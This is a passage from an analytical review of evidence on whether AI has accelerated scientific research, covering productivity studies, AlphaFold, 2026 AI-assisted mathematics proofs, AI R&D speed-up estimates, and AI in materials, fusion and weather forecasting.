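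The inventor Ray Kurzweil went much further in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If he is right, doubling times should keep getting shorter across technology in general, and growth in the number of researchers should not fully explain why.

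Kurzweil offered some evidence that doubling times were getting shorter. He calculated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, but every year by about 2000. If his figures are right, progress in computing accelerated. But they cover only one technology and don't account for the growing number of engineers working on computers.

Other evidence counts against a general law. A technology that makes its own improvement easier has a β below 0. Every β that Bloom and colleagues calculated was above 0, except one of their two estimates for cotton. Even for chips, where Kurzweil's law should fit best, β was 0.2. Total factor productivity in the United States also did not accelerate, although researchers had far better computers in the 2000s than in the 1930s.

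This record does not rule out acceleration caused by AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept that ideas are getting harder to find, because their argument depends on a jump in research effort. Kurzweil's law is harder to defend, because it describes acceleration as already under way.

### Whether discoveries became less disruptive

Growth rates and patent counts would not show a slowdown in which scientists increasingly refined old ideas instead of replacing them. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century.

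They measured this with the CD index, which is based on how later papers cite a paper. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of its sources, because the original then seems to have replaced them. It scores −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The index is the average of these scores. For example, if four of ten later papers cite only the original, three cite both and three cite only its sources, the index is (4 − 3)/10, or 0.1.

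The method fails when a database lists no references for a paper. Later papers then can't appear to cite its sources, so every citation counts as disruptive and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Holst and colleagues, attributes the reported decline to these records. They checked samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had the maximum score and no recorded references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references in the original documents. If such errors are more common in older records, they make early science look more disruptive than it was.

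Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline in disruptiveness remains when they use their critics' preferred data and index and exclude every work without references. They also found three times as many works without references in the critics' data as in their own. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, the remaining decline is as large as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

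In a 2025 study described in the same review, Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers and found that the trend almost vanished once they controlled for other factors. But their data covered 1995 to 2015, after the steepest part of the reported decline. They also left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work.

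The database errors are serious enough to cast doubt on the size of the original decline. The reply makes it likely that some decline is real, mostly before 1990, though the team that wrote it is defending its own finding. Even a real decline would not show that scientists make fewer major discoveries. If a field publishes 50 highly disruptive papers among 1,000 one year, and 50 among 10,000 a few decades later, its average disruptiveness will probably fall even though the number of major advances has not changed. The field would still have needed far more papers to produce the same 50 advances, which is the pattern Bloom's team found in chips.

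## Whether AI has already made research faster

Before AI, most fields kept up their pace only by adding researchers. If AI has changed this, technologies should now be improving faster than before, or at the same rate with less effort. Few studies measure either. Most compare the paper counts, citations or working hours of scientists who use AI with those of scientists who don't.

### More papers from scientists who use AI

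The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to tell from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified about 311,000, less than 1% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

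These figures compare two groups of people, so they don't show that AI tripled anyone's output. A scientist with a large laboratory, plenty of data and money for computing is more likely to publish a lot and also more likely to try AI early. Economists call this selection. The study may also widen the gap by counting anyone who has published a paper that used AI as an AI user. If one paper in a hundred used AI purely by chance, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers would have a 3% chance. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of the selection, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

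The same study is a main source for the claim that AI narrows science. Hao and colleagues used software that places papers on similar topics close together in an abstract space, then measured how much of that space random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less space than batches of other papers. The researchers describe this as a shrinking of the topics that scientists study, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Because so few of the papers used AI, the range of science as a whole is unlikely to have shrunk by anything close to 4.63%.

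The warning is more convincing about the direction of research. AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers are working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

Most of the AI in that study is older machine learning. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots instead. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and recorded which words it used more often than the originals did. They then counted each scientist as an AI user from the first abstract that showed the same pattern.

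After scientists adopted AI, their output rose by 36% in the archive for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences, relative to similar scientists who had not adopted it. The gains were largest for researchers who probably don't write in their first language. Biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89% more papers, while researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24–46% more. This pattern is consistent with AI making writing easier, but it provides little evidence about whether the research behind the papers went faster.

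### How a dating rule can create a productivity gain

Even the rise in papers may be partly an illusion. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that a scientist who submits several papers in a month has more chances to trigger the detector. If each paper has a probability p of triggering it, the chance of at least one detection among n papers is

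1 − (1 − p)^n

A scientist's adoption date therefore tends to fall in a busy month. The months before it by definition contain no detected papers, and such months tend to be quiet.

Suppose a scientist submits one paper a month on average, with the usual random variation, and the detector flags 20% of papers at random. The months before the first flagged paper contain only unflagged papers, so they average 0.8 papers. Later months can also include flagged papers, so they average one. Output appears to rise by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8), although the scientist's habits haven't changed.

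Renault and colleagues rebuilt the original analysis from public records, then replaced the AI detector with rules that could not detect AI. They also ran the detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed. The table converts their average results into percentages.

| Rule for dating "adoption" | Apparent rise in output afterwards |
|---|---|
| First abstract that the AI detector picks out | 43% |
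| First abstract that contains a common word ("data", "paper" or "find") | 45% |
| First paper that a random draw picks out | 35% |
| First abstract that the AI detector picks out, using data from before ChatGPT | 12% |

A scientist who "adopts" the word "data" seems to gain as much as one who adopts a chatbot. Renault and colleagues conclude only that this method can't reveal the effect of chatbots, not that there is none. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines their objection and defends the link between AI use and output. But a robust association need not be causal, and Kusumegi and colleagues had already said that their study did not identify cause and effect. Their data also end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, so the true effect could now be larger than their estimate.

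### Whether the papers are better

More papers would matter more if their quality hadn't fallen. Kusumegi and colleagues tested the old rule of thumb that polished, complex writing is a sign of careful work. Papers written without AI were more likely to reach a journal or conference if their writing was more complex, but AI-assisted papers were less likely to. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. These results show that writing style has become a misleading guide to the quality of AI-assisted papers, but they don't show that such papers are worse on average.

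A small but growing share of new papers contain fabricated references. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate of one per 2,828.

Papers that use AI as a research method score higher on one measure of creativity. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Liangping Ding, Cornelia Lawson and Philip Shapira compared about 700,000 of these papers with 430,000 others, all from 2004 to 2024. They scored each paper's creativity by averaging its rankings for novelty and citations. After they adjusted for field, year and team size, AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth, according to the study's summary. The detailed results range from 4.8 to 11.6 points. These differences are large because the average chance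 is only about 10%.

The size of the gain depends on how the study defines novelty. One of its two measures gives higher scores to papers that cite journals rarely cited together. A biologist who uses image-recognition software has to cite both biology and computer science, so the paper scores as novel whatever it finds. Ding, Lawson and Shapira concede that this may explain much of the result for papers that apply a ready-made AI tool, which have the largest gains on this measure.

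The other measure avoids this problem because it is based on new phrases that later papers reuse. By this measure, ready-made tools raised the chance of a top creativity score by only about 3 percentage points, while papers that adapted an AI model to a problem in their own field gained 8.5 to 10 points. This is better evidence that AI can contribute to new ideas, although half of the score comes from citations, which also reflect fashion. The larger gain may also be partly because stronger research groups are the ones able to adapt a model.

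### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2 allows a cleaner test because it arrived suddenly and has one well-defined task, predicting protein structures. In July 2021, biologists gained free access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, traced the tool's influence through 5 million papers, patents and protein structures, comparing researchers whose work built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists.

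Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimentally determined structures to the public database but published only 2.5% more papers. Their structures also differed more from those already known, though the images were less sharp. AlphaFold's apparent effect on output therefore depends heavily on whether we count structures or papers. Structures are closer to discoveries than papers are in this field, so the larger increase would be good news if AlphaFold had caused it.

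The field's total output casts doubt on whether AlphaFold made its users more productive. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that biologists determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold's release. If its users had previously produced half of all structures, and AlphaFold had raised their output by 45%, the total would have grown by more than a fifth. So either the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, or its users' gains coincided with a decline elsewhere. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule out selection. They also inferred use from citations, which overstates how many researchers rely on the tool.

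AlphaFold changed how biologists work by aiding their experiments rather than replacing them. To turn X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional model, biologists often start from a template, such as the known structure of a similar protein. AlphaFold can supply a template when no such structure exists. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's work, reports that the share of projects using a template rose by 21 percentage points for proteins without a similar known structure.

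Hill and Stein also reduced the problem of selection by comparing proteins instead of scientists. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Its predictions added little for these proteins but a great deal for the other 92%. Basic research on the proteins without a structure grew by 16–25% relative to research on the others, and by more than 35% by 2024. New papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which strengthens the case that AlphaFold caused the growth.

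But a relative increase in research on some proteins can come from scientists switching to them as well as from more research in total. The increase is therefore clearer evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of biology than that it sped biology up. Hill and Stein found no matching increase in early drug tests on the newly predicted proteins up to 2024. They suggest that biologists first have to learn which of these proteins matter in disease. This is the kind of weak link that Benjamin Jones warned about, although three years is a short time in drug development.

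### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

Scientists say that AI saves them time. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used AI every day.

A scientist who saves seven hours of a 50-hour week could produce about 16% more in the same time. That gain is useful but far below the threefold difference in papers that Hao and colleagues found, which is another reason to think much of that difference comes from selection. The 16% is also an upper limit unless AI improves the quality of the work too. Scientists estimated the hours themselves, and they may remember the time AI saved on a draft better than the time they spent correcting it. Castellacci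 and colleagues cite a model in which AI creates new work, such as verification and compliance, so researchers may end up working longer.

About 41% of the scientists in the survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. That supports the concern about validation, but research can speed up even while the backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight. If it now thinks of twenty and tests ten, its backlog grows by ten a month instead of two, yet it tests 25% more hypotheses. The survey shows where scientists feel held up, but the number of completed tests would be a better measure of pace.

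### The materials laboratory that MIT disowned

For several months, one paper seemed to provide the evidence that the other studies lacked. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). The paper reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, in randomly ordered groups, and that those who had the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

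The design would have solved most of the problems in the studies above. Random timing would have removed selection bias, and the results covered discoveries and products as well as papers. The paper also had the details that readers expect from careful work, such as a survey with 447 replies and a comparison of its 44% response rate with the typical rate in leading economics journals. Leading economists praised it, and the press covered it widely.

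In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. It gave no further details, citing student privacy.

The paper was the main support for the idea that AI had already sped up discovery in a working industrial laboratory, and that this had led to more patents and products. Commentators also used it to argue that AI helps the best scientists most, because they are better at judging which suggestions to test, and that it makes scientists' work less satisfying. These claims could still be true, but the 44% figure is not evidence for any of them. The claim about the best scientists already conflicted with experiments on writing and coding, in which less skilled workers gained most, as Castellacci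 and colleagues note.

The episode also left a gap in the evidence on energy. Better materials are among the discoveries most needed to address climate change, and this paper had seemed to be the most direct measurement of AI's effect on finding them.

### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest acceleration has come in mathematics, which doesn't need laboratories. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. A few days later, a DeepMind team used a system called AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine more of Erdős's problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last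 days of human relevance* that the system also wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean.

Aaronson reports in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that by August an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned what happens when players who can use quantum physics play many copies of a game at once. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years on this question as a graduate student. He says this batch, unlike some earlier AI results, answered questions he felt deeply were important.

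In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computation to produce the 166-page solution (Aaronson 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*).

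A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

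Mathematicians had worked on several of these problems for decades, so it is hard to describe 2026 as a continuation of the old trend. It is less clear how much of the progress is due to AI alone. The Navier-Stokes proof built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that he and Alpöge had made significant progress in August and that rumours of their method reached OpenAI. OpenAI disputes his account. Alpöge also guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

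Speed and research productivity also differ here. If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, OpenAI's $15 million would have employed a hundred of them for a year. So AI may have solved the problem through far more research effort as well as better use of it. This makes little difference to the pace of discovery while companies are willing to pay, but it would matter for a field with less money or less famous problems.

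### AI research on AI

The best evidence of a rise in a growth rate comes from AI development. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research.

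This is acceleration in the strict sense, though a decade at twice the old growth rate would bring only twenty years of progress. The estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, and AI may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

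*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a more specific skill, research judgement. It gave people and AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Participants chose which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, which separated judgement from programming skill. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models from a year earlier would have been well behind the experts.

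*TasteVal* bears on the dispute over whether thinking can replace experiments. If choosing experiments better lets researchers learn as much from fewer than half as many, a laboratory can get more done without new equipment. The study's eight problems are too few to show how general this is, but the result is evidence against the view that AI can only produce more ideas and leave people to choose between them.

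### Why quick checks matter

Mathematicians and AI researchers can test ideas quickly and cheaply, but most laboratory scientists cannot. Independent checkers needed about a day to verify 17 million lines of Lean code, while determining a single protein structure by experiment can take years.

AI gets more attempts at a problem, and learns more from each, in fields where ideas can be checked quickly than in slow ones. A team that gets an answer every day can try 365 ideas in sequence in a year, while one that waits a month for each answer can try twelve. When a computer can mark the answers, developers can also train a model on huge numbers of problems, which makes the AI itself better.

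AlphaFold lies between these extremes. DeepMind could train and test it on roughly 130,000 different protein structures that biologists had spent about fifty years determining. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when it is applied to a clearly defined bottleneck for which data already exist. Few fields have a comparable dataset, and building one takes the slow experiments that AI would otherwise help researchers avoid.

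The skill that *TasteVal* measured might carry over to laboratories more easily than proof-writing does. In the earlier example of a battery project, AI cut seven months of thinking to about two days but left three months of testing. If the testing consists of many short experiments, one after another, and better choices reduce their number by a factor of 2.3, testing takes 1.3 months instead of three. The whole project then runs about seven times as fast as it would without AI, rather than 3.3 times. If the testing is a single three-month trial of how a battery ages, better choices save no time within the project, though they may prevent a wasted trial.

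Laboratory results are also harder to interpret than a training score. An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, a sample was contaminated, or a technician set the wrong temperature. Choosing experiments well on a computer does not show that an AI model can tell these causes apart.

A check also covers only what researchers ask it to check. Alpöge's attempt to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical writing passed 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet have an explanation they can learn from. The lack of an explanation may matter less in engineering, where people can use a catalyst they don't fully understand, though they would still have to make it, test it and show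 that it lasts.

### The pace of science as a whole

Castellacci and colleagues compare five kinds of evidence on research productivity and find mixed results. Scientists publish more, AI-assisted work attracts a larger share of citations, and experiments show gains in writing and coding, but novelty and breakthroughs have not risen similarly. The researchers conclude that there is good evidence of gains for individual scientists, but not of acceleration across the whole research system.

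The evidence that AI has not made research faster is weaker than it seems. The studies cited on novelty and breakthroughs date from 2011, 2020 and 2023, so they could not have detected the effects of recent models. They are better evidence of a slowdown before today's AI than of AI's failure to reverse it. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are also too new to appear in most measures of citations or later use, and any drugs or devices that result from current research will take even longer to appear.

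Even a reliable average of how much faster science now moves could mislead. If fields that make up 5% of research moved ten times as fast and all the others gained 10%, the average pace of science would be about 55% higher, though researchers in most fields would hardly notice a change. Nobody has yet produced such an average or clearly measured a faster pace across science. The gains in mathematics and AI research are large, but the pace of energy research has to be judged from its own results.

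## What AI has contributed to energy and climate research

AI's contributions to energy and climate research are at very different stages. Weather services publish AI forecasts every day, and AI systems have controlled the plasma in fusion experiments. In materials research, AI has proposed millions of compounds, but chemists have made only a tiny fraction of them.

### A search that left 23 battery materials

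Most lithium-ion batteries use a flammable liquid electrolyte to carry ions between their electrodes, so a solid that conducts lithium ions well could make the batteries safer. In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory searched for such a solid.

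The researchers started with known crystal structures and replaced their elements with others that carry the same electric charge. This produced 32.6 million candidates, which they put through a series of tests.

| Test | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Starting list | 32,598,079 |
| Would the compound be stable, or break down into others? | 589,609 |
| Does it contain enough lithium and block electrons? | 8,795 |
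| Does it withstand the voltages inside a battery? | 583 |
| Do more exact calculations confirm that it is stable, and do lithium ions move through it easily? | 147 |
| Is it soft, light and free of costly elements? | 23 |

The order of the tests saves computation. The early ones use machine-learning models that approximate quantum-mechanical calculations and run thousands of times faster. The slow calculations come later, when few candidates remain. The whole search took less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines, and 18 of the 23 candidates left at the end had compositions that nobody had reported before.

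The laboratory results were less impressive. The researchers tried to make three of the 23, plus a newly predicted form of a known compound. Three of the four attempts produced the same well-known material. The fourth produced a chloride of sodium, lithium and yttrium with the predicted structure. But its ionic conductivity at 100°C was only about 1/55 of what the simulation had predicted for room temperature, even though heat should have raised it. The best solid electrolytes conduct ions several thousand times better. Chen and colleagues still consider this family of compounds viable for further development, because replacing a third of the sodium with lithium had raised the conductivity about 37-fold.

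Small errors in a simulation can cause large errors in predicted conductivity. Ions moving through a crystal have to cross energy barriers, and their chance of crossing depends exponentially on the barriers' height. At room temperature, underestimating a barrier by 0.1 electronvolts makes the predicted conductivity almost 50 times too high. The review *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) describes a search that narrowed 700,000 lithium compounds to about 130 candidates. The search systematically underestimated these barriers, and the candidates still need checking. Extra training on relevant examples can correct much of the bias. But real electrolytes also have defects and boundaries between their grains, which can slow ions in ways that a simulation of a perfect crystal misses.

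A search can also discard good materials. Chen and colleagues admit that most known solid electrolytes, including some of the best conductors, would have failed their voltage test. They made the test strict to limit their laboratory work to a few candidates.

The search sped up the choice of which material to make, but the IEA's *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024) estimates that finding a material by computer is less than half of the innovation task.

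### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

DeepMind's GNoME, published in November 2023, searched for stable crystals of every kind instead of materials for one purpose. It predicted 2.2 million new crystals and classed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. In these calculations, a crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. More than a tenth of the stable crystals contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of them impractical. The chemists also picked ten stable crystals at random and found a known compound with a closely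 related structure for each.

Their most serious objection concerns disorder. GNoME often assigns very similar elements, such as the metals terbium and samarium, to separate positions in a crystal. Its energy calculations apply at absolute zero, where such an arrangement can look stable. In a hot furnace, the two metals would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variant of a known compound. One mixed crystal can therefore appear in the database as several "new" ordered ones.

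The symmetry of the predicted crystals supports this objection, because separating similar atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, reports that fewer than 2% of known crystals have only the most basic symmetry. Cheetham and Seshadri found that about 10% of GNoME's stable crystals do.

A DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic. The paper reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that GNoME can identify crystals that exist. But those laboratories made them without its help, so the number doesn't show that GNoME sped up discovery.

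### The robots at Berkeley

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to make predicted materials faster. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the pattern with the one expected from the target compound and changes the recipe if the synthesis seems to have failed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

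Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They thought two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements are mixed across the same crystal sites, not the ordered versions A-Lab was trying to make. They also found that the software's analysis was unreliable. A mixture of familiar compounds can produce much the same pattern as a new one, so a good match with the target is weak evidence of a new compound until someone has ruled out the alternatives.

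The A-Lab team replied in 2026 with *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They explain that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily to science.

The two sides still disagree about what counts as success, because the A-Lab team accepts partly disordered versions of a target. But the correction withdraws the claim that made the original paper famous. The remaining achievement is speed. The IEA says A-Lab can process up to 100 times as many samples a day as a laboratory run by people, but this is useful only if A-Lab can correctly identify what it has made.

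Identification is less of a problem when robots try to improve a known type of material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a group of four robotic modules that carried out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. Rainbow searched for recipes that gave bright, pure light at six chosen energies, then scaled up production 30-fold. The robots could measure the light directly, which gave them a quick and relevant test of each attempt. Few energy materials have such a test. A battery material, for example, also has to survive years of use.

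### How often predicted compounds can be made

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), from the University of Florida, is the best recent test of such predictions. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly so. Only three were new to science and formed a predicted structure. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Another ten formed with their atoms mixed, as the critics of GNoME and A-Lab would have expected.

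The failures don't prove the other compounds are impossible. The Florida team used only arc melting, which fuses the ingredients with an electric arc, and a gentler method might have worked for some. Most of the databases' entries come from conventional physics calculations, not AI, but AI models trained on those calculations tend to rely on the same assumption of perfect order.

Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their results with earlier attempts by other groups to make predicted compounds. One group made 15 of 16, another made none of 15, and a third made seven of 16, but six of those seven were already known. The most successful group had limited its search to a well-understood family of compounds, so expertise may matter as much as the size of the search.

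Laboratories could also avoid many failures by screening compounds before heating anything. The Florida team used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's chemical formula. The estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten mixed compounds and 20% or less for the three successful new ones.

### Newer systems and companies

By 2026, AI agents could run much of the search themselves. A Chinese news report, *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* ("Scholars use AI to predict superconductors, and four have been made and shown to superconduct") by 赵 (2026), describes ElementsClaw, an agent from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's Damo Academy. It searched 2.4 million crystals for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The search took 28 hours on a single graphics chip and produced 68,000 candidates.

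The researchers made four of these compounds and confirmed that all four superconduct, which is stronger evidence than a list of predictions. The agent had designed one of the four from scratch. But the best of them works only below 6.5 kelvin, or about −267°C, while niobium-titanium, an alloy engineers have used for decades, superconducts up to about 9 kelvin. The new compounds won't improve power lines, but they show that an agent can find real superconductors. Zhao doesn't say how many other candidates the team tried and failed to make.

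General-purpose language models do worse at proposing compounds that people could make. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven models on finding heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven found new materials that passed the computational tests, and the best model averaged four per run. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible recipe.

It is hard to establish that a material designed by AI is new. The best-known laboratory success of MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystal structures, was a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

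Investors are betting that the next systems will do better. Periodic Labs, a US company that combines AI with automated laboratories, raised $300 million in 2025 and began by looking for superconductors, according to Dataconomy's *Periodic Labs raises 300m for AI robotic labs* (2025). One founder, Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, worked on materials discovery at DeepMind and coauthored the A-Lab paper. The company plans to collect the data from all its experiments, which could let models learn from failed recipes that are scarce in published research.

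The valuation of CuspAI, a British company that uses generative AI to design materials, rose fivefold in nine months, according to the newsletter *The Lattice*. Investment in CuspAI and Periodic Labs reflects what investors expect, not what either company has made. A material from either company that outperformed those on sale, and that other laboratories could reproduce, would be much better evidence of progress.

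### Controlling a fusion plasma

Most of the largest fusion experiments use a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold the plasma away from the walls. The plasma is unstable, so a control system has to adjust the coils thousands of times a second. Engineers usually design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and adapting them to a new plasma shape takes considerable work.

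Reinforcement learning can replace these with one neural network that learns by trial and error. In a simulated tokamak, the network receives magnetic measurements and sets the voltage of each coil. A program scores each attempt by how closely the plasma matches the desired shape, and training adjusts the network to raise the score. Training in simulation allows thousands of mistakes that would be costly or dangerous in a reactor. Engineers then run the trained network on the real machine.

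DeepMind and the Swiss team in Lausanne published their results in *Nature* in 2022. Their network controlled 19 coils on a real tokamak, updating its commands 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. In 2024 a team led from Princeton reported using reinforcement learning at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid tearing instabilities, which can end the reaction. The team trained a model to predict up to 300 milliseconds ahead when the plasma was at risk of an instability. A controller then adjusted the plasma's heating and shape to keep the risk low.

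Both experiments used real machines, so their results are further along than most predictions of new materials. But neither measured how much sooner a fusion power plant might be built.

Better control also does not solve the main engineering problems of fusion. Fast neutrons from the reaction damage the reactor's structure, so a power plant needs materials that can survive them for years. Most designs use tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and a plant would have to make its own from lithium as it runs. The plant would also have to sell electricity at a price that customers will pay. AI might help with each of these problems, but engineers would need to test the solutions in reactors or radiation facilities that take years to build.

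### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting is the clearest success. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. A learned model instead trains on several decades of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later, without being given equations for these movements. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, it makes 40 predictions in a row, each based on the ones before it.

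In 2023, DeepMind's AI weather model GraphCast beat the main single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely regarded as the world's best, on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one Google AI chip, while the conventional model needs a supercomputer. A later DeepMind model, GenCast, produces a range of possible forecasts to show uncertainty. It beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97% of measures.

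Weather services adopted the method quickly. ECMWF began running its own AI model in February 2025, alongside its physics model. It reported that the AI model did up to 20% better on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models in December 2025. It said one of them used 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent, but was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones.

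The savings apply only to running the forecast. Weather services still use physics models to combine observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations into the forecast's starting point. A similar process produced the historical data used to train the AI models.

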